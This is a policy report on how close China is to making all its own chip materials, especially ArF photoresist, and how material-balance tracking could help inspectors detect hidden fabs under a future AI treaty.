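# When China could make all its own chip materials, and what that would do to treaty verification

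## What would full independence in chip materials mean?

A computer chip is a set of electronic circuits that a factory, called a fab, builds up layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Besides machines, fabs need a steady supply of very pure materials, such as the wafers themselves, light-sensitive liquids, etching gases, acids and polishing pastes. Companies in Japan, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Germany make most of the materials that are difficult to produce. The trade association SEMI (2026) put world sales of chip materials at $73.2 billion in 2025. China bought $15.6 billion of that, more than any market except Taiwan.

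The Chinese government wants its own industry to take over the supply of chip materials. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes home-grown AI chips as a national priority and stresses how hard it is to reproduce in one country a supply chain that now runs through half a dozen. The outcome matters for arms control because a state that signed a treaty limiting AI and then built a secret fab would have to keep that fab supplied, and foreign sellers would have records of anything it bought from them. If China made everything at home, there would be no such records. But "made at home" can describe several different situations, and telling them apart requires knowing roughly what a fab uses.

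### One wafer's path through a fab

The most important chips for AI are advanced logic chips, the processors of the 7-nanometre generation or newer used in AI data-centre accelerators. Each starts as part of a blank wafer. The wafer's maker purifies silicon to 99.999999999 per cent, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Chemistry in Semiconductors and Electronics* (2024), then melts it and draws it into a single cylindrical crystal. The maker slices the crystal into wafers, then grinds and polishes them. Advanced fabs use wafers 300 millimetres across. Khan (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, noted that making them smooth and pure enough takes a lot of know-how that engineers gain only by doing the work.

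The fab's first step is deposition, which lays a thin film over the whole wafer. Often the fab feeds in a vapour of a chemical called a precursor, which reacts at the surface and leaves a solid layer. In the most precise version of this method, the layer can be a single atom thick. For metals, fabs commonly use sputtering instead. Argon ions strike a block of pure metal, called the target, and knock loose atoms that settle on the wafer.

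Next, to print the pattern, a machine spins the wafer to spread photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, across it. There is usually an anti-reflective coating under the resist and sometimes a protective topcoat over it. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a photomask (or, in the newest machines, reflects it off one) onto the resist, which changes chemically wherever the light lands. The photomask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of one chip design. Masks have their own supply chain, since each one starts as a mask blank, a coated plate with no pattern yet. Producing the light also uses up materials, because the lasers in most of these machines run on mixtures of neon, argon, krypton and fluorine.

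A liquid developer washes away the exposed resist, leaving gaps in the coating. The fab etches the film below through those gaps, usually with reactive gases such as fluorocarbons and sometimes with acids. At certain layers it also fires charged atoms of boron, phosphorus or arsenic into the silicon to change how well it conducts. Solvents or plasma then strip off the leftover resist. Between steps, the fab cleans the wafer in baths of sulphuric acid, hydrogen peroxide, ammonia or hydrofluoric acid, since a stray particle can ruin a chip. Each new layer leaves the surface uneven, so the fab presses the wafer against a polyurethane pad wet with slurry, a mixture of fine abrasive and corrosive chemicals, until it is flat enough to print on again.

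Making a chip involves thousands of steps and can take more than three months, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an explainer for the Dutch machine maker ASML. The American Chemistry Council counts about 500 process chemicals used to make a single chip, which typically do not remain in it. They leave the fab as waste, so the fab has to keep buying more to keep running.

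SEMI (2026) sorts chip materials into ten classes for its market data: silicon wafers, silicon-on-insulator wafers, photomasks, photoresists, ancillaries (the chemicals that accompany resist), gases, process chemicals, sputtering targets, polishing materials and "other". Classes this broad are a crude guide to independence, because a fab needs particular products within each one. For example, a resist designed for one wavelength of light will not work at another.

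A fab also cannot immediately swap one supplier's product for an equivalent. It must first qualify the new material by running trial wafers and checking the results. The concern is yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work, which contamination can lower. According to the National Interest's *Critical Materials Can Make or Break America’s Semiconductor Supply Chains*, the risk of impurities makes advanced fabs reluctant to change suppliers. A 2021 case gives some indication of how disruptive a sudden change can be. The Japanese resist maker Shin-Etsu paused supplies to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip manufacturer, and the market research firm TrendForce relays a report that SMIC's efficiency fell by around 20 per cent. So a Chinese material can perform well in the laboratory and still be some way from replacing an import.

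### Why Chinese fabs print the same layer more than once

The "7-nanometre" in a process name no longer measures anything on the chip. Grunewald and Phenicie compare it to 4G and 5G, because it labels a generation. Each generation packs more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reached volume production at this generation in 2018, and SMIC did in 2023.

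How fine a pattern a fab can print depends heavily on the wavelength of the light it uses. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography uses 248-nanometre light from krypton-fluoride (KrF) lasers or 193-nanometre light from argon-fluoride (ArF) lasers, and the matching photoresists are named after the lasers. The best DUV machines, called immersion scanners, sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5-nanometre light and needs a different photoresist.

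Only ASML makes EUV machines, and China cannot buy them. In 2019 the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. When a rumour spread in June 2026 that a machine might have reached China, ASML denied it. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, gave reasons to believe the company, noting that an EUV system weighs about 180 tonnes and needs extensive installation and support.

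Chinese fabs therefore use DUV machines and expose the most demanding layers several times. In the simplest version, the fab coats the wafer, prints every second line of the pattern, etches those lines into a temporary layer called a hard mask, then strips the resist and cleans the wafer. It then applies new anti-reflective coating, resist and topcoat, and prints the lines in between through a second photomask. The same layer might need only one coat of resist, one mask and one etch with EUV, but DUV needs two of each, with more cleaning and measuring in between. Some layers need three or four exposures.

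*The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think-tank, puts a modern 7-nanometre chip at more than 80 lithography steps. On DUV machines, the dozen or so most critical layers need double or quadruple patterning. The paper estimates that Chinese fabs spend one and a half to two times as many immersion-scanner hours on each wafer as TSMC does when it can use EUV. Resist use should rise with scanner hours, because every extra pass needs its own coat. In 2018 the Belgian research centre imec calculated that, compared with a process that used immersion DUV throughout, using EUV for part of the work would remove roughly 60 per cent of the process steps, and EUV single exposure roughly 80 per cent. These figures are probably at the high end, since imec was making the case for EUV.

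SEMI (2025) attributed double-digit growth in worldwide sales of photoresists, ancillaries and polishing materials during 2024 to the greater complexity and number of steps in advanced chips. Low yields also increase the amount of material used per working chip. Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20 per cent for the 5-nanometre process that SMIC is developing on DUV machines. At that yield, a fab uses five chips' worth of silicon, resist and acid for every chip that works.

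DUV machines may also become harder to get. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous lithography engineer, describes a US bill, the MATCH Act, that would ban sales of all immersion scanners to China. About 350 are already running there, according to the same source, and they would keep using photoresist for as long as China could keep them in repair.

### Sold by China, made in China, or Chinese all the way down

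If an official announces that China has become independent in photoresist, the claim could mean that Chinese companies now sell most of the resist that Chinese fabs buy. It could instead mean that plants in China make the resist, whoever owns them, or that its ingredients, and the ingredients of those ingredients, are Chinese too.

A photoresist can count as Chinese and still depend on foreign ingredients. Resists are blends of a polymer resin that forms the coating, a compound that reacts to light, a solvent and small amounts of additives. Specialist chemical companies make the resins and other components, often for resist makers elsewhere. Mitsubishi Chemical of Japan, for example, sells a raw material for photoresists under the name Lithomax, according to TrendForce. If a company in Shanghai imported an ingredient of this kind from Japan, blended it into an ArF resist and sold the resist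 to a local fab, the sale would count as Chinese whether sales were tallied by the seller's nationality or by where the last production step took place. But if the Japanese supplier stopped shipping, the Shanghai company could make no more resist once its stock of the ingredient ran out.

| Where a Chinese fab's photoresist comes from | Chinese seller | Made in China | Chinese ingredients | What still crosses the border |
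|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Japanese company's plant in Japan | No | No | No | Finished resist |
| A Japanese company's plant in China, using Japanese resin | No | Yes | No | Resin |
| A Chinese company's plant in China, using Japanese resin | Yes | Yes | No | Resin |
| A Chinese company's plant in China, using Chinese resin and other ingredients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The Shanghai company is invented, but the weakness is real. In a 2021 review of the industry, Khan attributed China's reliance on imported resist partly to limited access to certain raw materials, along with a lack of experience and production technology. Some Chinese firms have since tried to close the gap. According to an undated article, *China developing critical chipmaking supply chains*, Hubei Dinglong designed its own monomers (the small molecules that link up into a resin) and its own resins for KrF and ArF resists.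 Two Chinese chipmakers had evaluated the products and placed orders totaling a little over one million yuan (about $137,000), which is closer to a trial than to a fab's regular supply.

China's position is much stronger one stage earlier, at the mine. By Khan's figures, in 2019 it accounted for 64 per cent of the world's primary production of silicon, about 84 per cent of tungsten and nearly 96 per cent of low-grade gallium. Many deposition materials are little more than purified forms of raw materials that China mines in quantity. It has relied on foreign suppliers mainly for the purification and the chemistry, so a material can be mined and used in China but still depend on a foreign plant to process it.

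Full materials independence, the strictest of these conditions, is the ability to make advanced logic at useful volume with no material, or ingredient of a material, from a foreign supplier. The definition includes volume because a few qualified drums of resist will not run a fab. It excludes machines, so China could in principle meet it while still printing every wafer on Dutch scanners. Relying on a foreign-owned plant inside China would fall short, even if the plant bought everything locally. Its sales would not pass through customs, but the parent company would still know how much it had sold and to whom.

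### Why a treaty would care

No treaty limiting AI is in force, but most ways of writing one would involve chips, because developers need very large numbers of them to train the most capable systems. Grunewald and Phenicie gave about 25,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4, and the numbers were rising when they wrote. A treaty might cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, or the number of AI chips that each country may hold. Either way, inspectors would need a reasonably complete count of the chips. An undeclared fab would produce chips outside that count. It could be an entire fab that a state hides from inspectors, or a hidden production line inside a known fab, and it would not have to be large. If a wafer holds 50 big AI chips and only a fifth of them work, 25,000 chips would take 2,500 wafers, and 250,000 chips would take 25,000 wafers, which a single large fab can process in a month.

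A state might be able to hide a fab building, but hiding its supplies is harder, because the fab needs fresh wafers, resist, gases and slurry for as long as it runs, and repeated DUV exposure raises the amounts. Stockpiling helps only so far, because high-end photoresists keep for just three to six months, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report cited by TrendForce. When the supplies come from abroad, the exporting company and its government have shipment records that the state with the hidden fab cannot edit, and inspectors could compare those records with what the declared fabs ought to be using. When a Chinese company blends resist in China from Chinese resin, Chinese companies and authorities hold all the records.

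## How would tracking materials expose a hidden fab?

Input-based verification infers undeclared chip production from records of the materials and equipment that fabs must buy. Verifiers can estimate roughly how much photoresist, gas and silicon a fab should be buying from the number of wafers it reports processing, then look for sales well beyond that amount.

Nuclear inspectors have kept similar accounts for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how states that have renounced nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material and where they keep it, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly check the declared amounts. Missing plutonium is dangerous in itself because a state could put it in a bomb, whereas missing photoresist would worry inspectors only as a sign that someone had been printing chips.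 They would have to estimate how many wafers the missing photoresist could have coated, and then how many chips those wafers could have yielded, with some uncertainty at each step.

### From wafers to litres

Inspectors could, for example, track the photoresist for ArF immersion scanners, the machines that print the finest layers in a Chinese 7-nanometre fab. The state would first declare every fab that uses this resist, how many wafers each one starts per month, and how many coats each process needs. Inspectors would multiply wafers by coats by the volume of resist per coat to get each fab's expected consumption.

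The volume of resist per coat has to include what the fab throws away. The Semiconductor PFAS Consortium's *PFAS Release Mapping from Semiconductor Manufacturing Photolithography Processes* (2023), an industry study of how a family of fluorine compounds leaves fabs as waste, traces where the resist goes. Most of it flies off the spinning wafer into a bowl. Some stays in the bottle, and the fab loses more when it cleans equipment and changes filters. None remains on the finished chip, so inspectors could not work out how much resist had been used by examining the chips. They would need a reliable figure for consumption per wafer.

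Resist makers would report the product, volume, buyer and delivery address of each sale. Inspectors comparing these reports with the declarations might find a known fab buying more resist than its wafers require, or a buyer, perhaps a trading company, with no connection to any declared fab. Either could have an innocent explanation, such as a spoiled batch or a new process in testing. Inspectors could therefore use the comparison to decide where to ask questions, but a treaty would also have to give them the right to see records and visit sites.

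The declarations would have to cover much more than AI chips. Makers of memory chips and 28-nanometre logic use the same class of resist, so if inspectors left out those fabs, the fabs' purchases would look like a hidden fab's.

### The material balance

For a whole country, the sum is a material balance:

hidden use = imports + domestic output + drawdown of stocks − exports − declared use

Drawdown is the amount by which stocks fell over the period, and it is negative if they grew. Each figure would come from a different set of records.

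| Figure | Who would supply it | What inspectors could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | Foreign suppliers and their customs agencies | Chinese customs records |
| Domestic output | Chinese chemical companies | Visits to their plants |
| Drawdown of stocks | Chinese fabs and distributors | Counts at the start and end of the period |
| Exports | Chinese customs | Customs records in the receiving countries |
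| Declared use | Chinese fabs, from wafers started and consumption per wafer | Wafer counts inside the fabs |

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country imports 50,000 litres of the resist in a year, makes 12,000, draws 1,000 from its stocks and exports 800. That leaves 62,200 litres to use. If its declared fabs used an estimated 58,000, then 4,200 litres are unexplained. The same gap would appear without a hidden fab if that estimate were about 7 per cent too low.

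Only the import figure comes from outside China. As long as Chinese companies make none of a material, all new supply is imported, and foreign suppliers' records show how much enters the country. Inspectors still need accurate figures for stocks and declared use, but a state that wanted to supply a hidden fab would have to conceal the extra purchases in those figures.

Stocktaking can be slow. According to an IAEA publication that Baker quotes, checking the inventory of a large nuclear plant may take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, and most of the 700 or so plants under inspection have this check every year. Bottles of resist are easier to count than scrap uranium, but a fab also keeps hundreds of other chemicals.

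### What researchers have proposed

In an appendix on how inspectors might keep track of AI chips, Baker describes three ways a state could make chips in secret and suggests monitoring purchases to help detect each one. In one, a declared fab with declared machines under-reports its production. Baker would have inspectors check the fab's purchases for undeclared materials, put instruments on the machines or their power supply to measure output, and permanently monitor the gates for undeclared chips leaving.

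Purchase records could expose a fab that processed more wafers than it admitted, but not one that reported every wafer and lied about its yield, because a wafer takes the same amount of resist whether ten of its chips work or thirty. Watching the fab's gates is the better defence against false yield reports.

Baker's second route is to install undeclared machines inside a declared fab. Inspectors would walk through the site, compare the building with its declared design to find secret rooms, and look for unexplained purchases of machines and materials. In practice, it may be hard to decide where one fab ends and another begins. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC buildings joined by a bridge, with an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. US export rules treat them as separate fabs, and the one making advanced logic is under sanctions. Resist delivered to one building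 could support production in the other, so inspectors would do better to calculate the materials balance for the whole site.

The third route is an undeclared fab. Inspectors cannot check its purchasing records because they do not know it exists, so Baker proposes monitoring fab suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of materials or machines. Satellites and other intelligence would be used to look for signs of construction, and short-notice "challenge" inspections would resolve suspicions about particular sites. Foreign suppliers matter most on this route because their records might show sales to a buyer the state has not declared.

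Baker refers only to "chip manufacturing materials", without naming any chemical or giving quantities. The appendix is meant to show that methods from nuclear arms control could be adapted to chips, and is explicitly not a policy recommendation. Baker counts at least five overlapping layers of defence against secret stocks of AI chips. The list of layers likely to catch at least 90 per cent of attempts includes purchase monitoring only as part of the combined methods for finding undeclared machines.

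*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes customs data analysis among its ten methods. Governments would search import and export records for unexplained movements of "critical hardware, equipment or raw materials". A surge well beyond the known needs of a region's declared facilities would indicate a violation. This is a simplified material balance that compares imports with declared needs. Governments can do it without the suspected country's permission, which they would need for most of the other figures in a material balance.

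Wasil and colleagues illustrate customs analysis with a surge in graphics processors, the finished chips used for AI, and name no raw material. They cite as a precedent Blue Lantern, a US programme that checks on exported defence goods before and after shipment. Their main concern is unauthorised data centres, so hidden fabs are peripheral to their work. They also note that a country could evade customs analysis by making the chips locally. Making the materials locally would work as well.

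*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to track the chip supply chain. In the first, known as chain of custody, companies would document each transfer and storage of components. In the second, intelligence agencies and an international body would track the major parts of the chain, from raw materials to cleanroom components and EUV machines. Scher and Thiergart rate the second as moderately feasible and expect it to need one to three years of preparation. However, they doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking, and they leave the details to future work.

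It is reasonable to doubt that tracking a material such as sulphuric acid would expose a hidden fab, because the acid has many other buyers. There is less reason for doubt with ArF immersion resist, which is made almost entirely for chip fabs, although tracking it would not show whether a fab makes AI processors or phone chips.

Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in tracking machines. They think the supply chain is so narrow that tracking critical components such as EUV machines would probably prevent covert production for years. A hidden fab in China would be hard to detect this way, because it could use DUV scanners that are already in the country. Inspectors could not learn much about those scanners from future machine sales, so they would be left with tracking the materials the scanners consume.

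Later proposals have not filled in the detail. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would monitor "key inputs to chip production" to prevent anyone from setting up an unmonitored supply chain. The commentary's example of an input is EUV machines, and the draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that negotiators would still have to write. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) does name a material, silicon wafers, but as something to withhold from certain countries. That is different from tracking wafer sales, because a supplier that has stopped selling to a country has no sales there to report.

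*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Its table of measures for controlling chip production has rows for fab equipment, fab inspections and production tracking, but none for materials. This may be partly because Koopmanschap and Barten folded narrower ideas into broader ones. They also argue that a fab able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect that to hold for some years.

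If they are right, there is little for material tracking to find yet. Their argument is strongest for a complete secret fab making the world's best chips. A hidden line in a known Chinese fab, running a 7-nanometre process that SMIC already uses openly, would be much easier to build, and its output could still matter to a treaty that limited how many chips a country could have.

### How much photoresist would a hidden fab use?

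The proposals don't give quantities, so this example assumes an undeclared fab that processes 5,000 wafers a month and uses DUV machines for all its lithography. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC has processed tens of thousands of wafers of the main processor for Huawei's AI chips, so 60,000 wafers a year would be a substantial operation by Chinese standards.

Each wafer would need roughly 35 coats of ArF immersion resist. That figure is an estimate, based on the dozen or so critical layers that Fedasiuk and Torres count in a 7-nanometre chip. At two to four exposures per layer, those layers need between 24 and 48 coats. If every coat takes 2 millilitres, the fab's annual demand is:

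5,000 wafers × 12 months × 35 coats × 2 millilitres = 4,200 litres

In bottles of 3.8 litres, that would be about 1,100 bottles, which one lorry could carry.

The 2 millilitres per coat is an assumption, and the least certain number in the calculation, because actual volumes vary with the resist and the machine. Fabs often wet the wafer with solvent first so that they need less resist. With 1 millilitre per coat the estimate falls to 2,100 litres, and with 4 it rises to 8,400. Varying the number of coats as well widens the range to about 1,400–11,500 litres.

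Environmental regulators make the same kind of estimate to work out how much of each chemical escapes from fabs. OECD's *Emission Scenario Document on Photoresist Use in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2010) provides a standard method for calculating a fab's daily resist use. The method relies on US data and is designed to overestimate use, so that regulators don't underestimate pollution. Treaty inspectors could not use it unchanged, because overestimating what declared fabs needed would leave room for a state to divert the difference.

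The PFAS Consortium said in 2023 that it would survey chipmakers for better figures and build a "mass balance model" of the fluorine compounds used in lithography. The model could be useful to inspectors because it would track how much of these compounds goes into a fab and where they end up. The consortium's members included Intel, TSMC and several of the main resist suppliers, but no chipmaker from mainland China. Inspectors would need separate figures for Chinese processes, which use extra exposures, and would probably have to take the measurements inside Chinese fabs.

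The number of chips per wafer depends on how many fit and how many work. A scanner can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which limits a single piece of silicon, or die, to 858 square millimetres. About 60 dies of that size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. At the low yield of 20% that Fedasiuk and Torres cite for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, each wafer gives 12 working chips, so the hidden fab would make 720,000 a year. At a 50% yield, it would make 1.8 million. Those totals would halve for accelerators that combine two dies.

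For a cost estimate, Baker assumed that a serious treaty violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. At 12 good chips per wafer, that is about 830 to 8,300 wafers, which need little photoresist.

| Working chips | Wafers needed | ArF immersion resist |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 830 | 60 litres |
| 100,000 | 8,300 | 580 litres |
| 720,000 (the hidden fab's annual output) | 60,000 | 4,200 litres |

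A national balance probably couldn't detect the chip production in the top row. Making that few chips is also an unlikely reason to build a secret fab, because a declared fab processing 5,000 wafers a month could make them in about five days. Records from inside the declared fab would be a better way to catch this production than import statistics.

A violation using Chinese chips would require more chips, however, and therefore more resist. According to a comparison published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think-tank, Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. If a violation took the equivalent of 100,000 leading Nvidia chips, a state using chips like Huawei's would need 500,000 to 800,000 of them, and about 2,900 to 4,700 litres of resist to make them. Making that many chips would take the imagined fab roughly a year.

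Tracking materials could be useful without guaranteeing that inspectors catch every hidden fab. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which concerns chips sold abroad, says checks should make detection likely enough that cheating becomes substantially more expensive or difficult. By that standard, a material balance would be worth having if it forced a state to build secret supply lines for resist, wafers and gases at the same time.

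### What the method depends on

For any one material, the comparison between sales and declared use works only under certain conditions:

- Inspectors know how much of the material each process consumes per wafer. Their uncertainty, added up over all the declared fabs, has to be smaller than the hidden fab's demand.
- Stocks are small, or inspectors have counted them. A state that had stored a large amount before the treaty began could supply a hidden fab without buying anything.
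- A few companies make the material, and their governments require them to report sales truthfully. It would take only one unreported seller to supply 4,200 litres.
- Smuggling is difficult. Customs officers and suppliers have to notice if goods sold to a third country move on to China.
- The hidden fab has no other source, such as a Chinese chemical plant.

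## When do forecasts say China could supply its own chip materials?

A Chinese chemical plant could supply a hidden fab only if its products were good enough for the fab to use, and Chinese suppliers' progress toward that varies widely by material. They already meet about half the country's demand for 300-millimetre wafers, but less than one per cent of its demand for ArF photoresist. Most forecasts for 2030 are about chips or chipmaking machines, so they offer little help in judging when Chinese suppliers will meet the remaining demand for materials.

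### What Chinese suppliers sell today

China has not published official self-sufficiency figures, as The Korea Times (2026) noted, so the available percentages come from trade associations, consultants and stockbrokers. Some of the brokers recommend shares in the companies they describe, which is a reason to be cautious about their optimism.

The most detailed figures for photoresist come from the China Electronic Materials Industry Association. The finance site JRJ published them in July in *Founder Securities: Lithography Materials Localise Faster Along the Whole Chain* (2026), a summary of a broker's research note. The estimate for wafers is by David Dai of Bernstein Research, in a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA (2026) republished. Several other figures come from *Materials for Integrated Circuit Manufacturing* by Handing Consulting (2026), a weaker source that reads more like promotion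 than research. *Up Ninefold*, in the Securities Times (2026), gives a rough ceiling for several materials, but the article also advertises two semiconductor funds. For wet chemicals (the acids, solvents and cleaning liquids), *Kaiyuan Securities: Wet Chemicals Enter the Fast Lane* (2026), another broker's note on JRJ, breaks down the world market but gives no figure for China's share.

The Chinese sources quote a "localisation rate", generally without saying whether it counts value or volume. The rates also lump all chip generations together.

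| Material | Share supplied by Chinese firms | Date | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm wafers | About 50% | 2025 | China's demand | Bernstein, in KrASIA |
| 300 mm wafers | 10–15% | May 2026 | China's use | Handing Consulting |
| Photoresist, g-line and i-line (for older chips) | 20–25% | July 2026 | China's use | Founder Securities |
| Photoresist, KrF | About 3% | July 2026 | China's use | Founder Securities |
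| Photoresist, ArF | Under 1% | July 2026 | China's use | Founder Securities |
| Specialty gases | Over 40% | May 2026 | China's use | Handing Consulting |
| Specialty gases | Mostly under 30% | September 2026 | China's use | Securities Times |
| Polishing slurry | 30% | May 2026 | China's use | Handing Consulting |
| Polishing pads | Under 10% | May 2026 | China's use | Handing Consulting |
| Sputtering targets | Over 50% | May 2026 | China's use | Handing Consulting |
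| Wet chemicals | No Chinese share given; Japanese firms have about 27% and Western firms 30% | August 2026 | World market for chip-grade chemicals | Kaiyuan Securities |

The two wafer figures are too far apart to describe the same year. Eswin Material Technology, China's largest maker of 300-millimetre wafers, expects its capacity to reach 1.2 million wafers a month in 2026, enough for 40 per cent of Chinese demand, which implies demand of about 3 million a month. A share of 10 to 15 per cent would then be 300,000 to 450,000 wafers, roughly a third of Eswin's expected capacity alone. Handing's figure is probably out of date. Eswin has grown fast. Xi'Eswin Material Technology's *Prospectus* (2025) put the company at only about 6 per cent of world shipments in 2024. But Bernstein cautions that actual output will depend on how fully the new plants run and how good their wafers are.

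Even the higher figure may be a poor guide to advanced logic. A chip industry executive told Nikkei that Chinese wafers are basically good enough for older chips, but that companies trying to make more advanced chips still need the leading foreign suppliers. SMIC has asked its customers to accept Chinese wafers, which gives the wafer makers a chance to prove their products in more kinds of chip.

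### Why the ArF photoresist share is so low

ArF resist is the most important of these materials for a Chinese 7-nanometre fab. According to Founder Securities, a 7-nanometre process can use ArF immersion lithography for more than 35 layers. A 40-nanometre process uses it for only a few. The Founder Securities figure is consistent with the 35 coats per wafer assumed earlier for a hypothetical hidden fab.

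Chinese companies make ArF resist but have sold very little of it. Nata Opto-electronic Material, one of the first to develop its own, earned just over 10 million yuan ($1.44 million) from it in 2024, according to the China Daily article *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (Ma, 2026). Tongcheng New Materials increased its ArF business by more than 800 per cent in 2025, according to a broker's review of its results, *Electronic Materials Business Continues Rapid Growth* (2026), though growth that fast is easier to reach from a tiny base.

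Production capacity does not seem to be the obstacle. Nata says it can make 50 tonnes of ArF resist a year, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026). Resist is about as dense as water, so that is around 50,000 litres. SemiAnalysis modelled SMIC as approaching 50,000 wafers a month on its advanced processes in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*. At 35 coats per wafer and 2 millilitres per coat, those wafers would need about 42,000 litres a year. On paper, Nata alone could supply all of it.

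Memory makers and older logic fabs also buy ArF resist, and some of Nata's capacity may be for dry ArF machines, which need a different product from immersion scanners. Still, given its large capacity and small sales, Nata has probably not persuaded many fabs to qualify its resist for their difficult layers. If a supplier did persuade them, the change could come quickly. Fifty thousand litres would be about twelve times the yearly needs of the hypothetical hidden fab.

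According to Founder Securities, the main Chinese logic and memory companies are adjusting their processes to suit domestic resists. This should help suppliers, because they no longer have to copy the Japanese product exactly. Founder says KrF resist volumes are already rising, while ArF resist is at the point of moving from testing to regular deliveries.

Founder also reports that China still imports most of the raw materials for its lithography chemicals, so by the strict definition of independence, its share for every type of resist must be lower than the table shows.

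### Gaps in the other figures

The classes that look stronger also have weak points. One is edge-bead remover, a solvent that cleans resist off the wafer's rim so that the resist does not flake off and contaminate the machines. According to the Tongcheng review, foreign firms are still the main suppliers of the purest grade, which advanced 300-millimetre processes use. Tongcheng's sales of it had only just passed 10 million yuan.

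Gas prices also suggest that China still relies on imports. The price in China of tungsten hexafluoride, which fabs use to deposit tungsten films, more than tripled in a year, and the Securities Times attributed this partly to supply cuts by producers in Japan. In July 2026 China's government temporarily banned exports of helium, which fabs use for cooling and as a protective gas, to keep more of it for industries such as chipmaking.

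Precursors and mask blanks are missing from most tallies. The best evidence on precursors comes from individual companies. When Hengkun New Materials of Xiamen applied to list its shares in Shanghai, it was already selling one common precursor for silicon oxide films in volume, according to the Chinese chip news site Laoyaoba. Customers were still testing its other silicon precursors and its metal precursors. Hengkun began by reselling imported materials to Chinese fabs and later developed its own replacements, so its total sales would exaggerate how much it makes itself.

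Self-sufficiency figures broken down by chip generation are easier to find for chipmaking machines than for materials. *Crisis breeds opportunities*, a June 2025 report by Ling, Tan and Au for the Singaporean bank DBS, puts China's self-sufficiency in etching machines at 50–60 per cent for older processes and under 15 per cent for advanced ones. If materials follow a similar pattern, China could make a respectable share of its chip materials overall while the few fabs that make AI chips still depend almost entirely on foreign suppliers.

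### Forecasts about chips

The best-known recent forecast is a plan by 13 executives of Chinese chip companies, including the chairmen of Yangtze Memory Technologies, a memory maker, and Naura, the country's largest maker of chip tools. The plan calls for China to meet 80 per cent of its own chip needs by 2030. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026), relaying Nikkei, describes it as a response to the government's priorities for 2026 to 2030. The plan comes from industry, although the state is a large investor in many of the companies involved. An earlier official plan sought 70 per cent by 2025 and fell well short, according to Manners (2026) in *China plan for 80% semiconductor self-sufficiency*.

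The roadmap starts from 33 per cent in 2024, measured as the share of supply within China that came from Chinese companies. Goldman Sachs, counting by value, estimated only 14 per cent for the same year and expects about 37 per cent in 2030, according to The Korea Times. The two forecasts imply similar growth, because the executives' 80 per cent is 2.4 times the roadmap's starting figure and Goldman's 37 per cent is 2.6 times its own. Much of the difference between the forecasts comes from what they count, so combining Goldman's 14 per cent with the roadmap's 80 per cent would badly overestimate how fast China expects to move.

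The Standard's *China targets higher chip self sufficiency to reduce US reliance says Nikkei* reports that some local governments have their own goals, and that Beijing's city government aims for 100 per cent self-sufficiency by 2027. Nikkei has also reported a target of 75 per cent for 2030.

These percentages don't measure where the materials come from. A processor that a Chinese fab makes on a Japanese wafer with Japanese resist counts as fully Chinese. China could therefore reach 100 per cent in chips while still importing all its ArF resist.

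A national total also doesn't have to include many advanced chips. SEMI expects China's share of world capacity for older chips to rise from 25 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in 2028, according to TrendForce. Fabs that make older chips can use materials that China already makes. The roadmap sets more modest targets for newer generations, with stable production at 14 nanometres by 2030 but only a line that companies have built and tested at 7 nanometres.

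Separate plans for advanced chips would make it harder for China to supply its own materials. Nikkei's sources say China wants to produce 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres within two years and to add another 500,000 a month by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. On the same assumptions as before, the extra 500,000 would need about 420,000 litres of ArF immersion resist a year, more than eight times Nata's stated capacity. Even with a much smaller expansion, Chinese resist makers would have to grow quickly to keep the same share.

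### Forecasts about tools

The 7-nanometre line in the roadmap is supposed to run entirely on Chinese machines, but it could still use imported materials.

The DBS report forecast that local tools could make up 50 to 60 per cent of the equipment in Chinese fabs by 2030, particularly for chips older than the 28-nanometre generation. Its first-page summary presents the same percentages as a forecast of "chip self-sufficiency", although they refer to equipment rather than chips.

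Chinese toolmakers' share of the equipment that mainland China uses rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, according to industry association figures in the Securities Times. Gerstl reports in *China Aims to Meet 80% of Its Own Chip Needs by 2030* that new fabs must now get half their equipment from domestic suppliers, but still lists materials among the main gaps.

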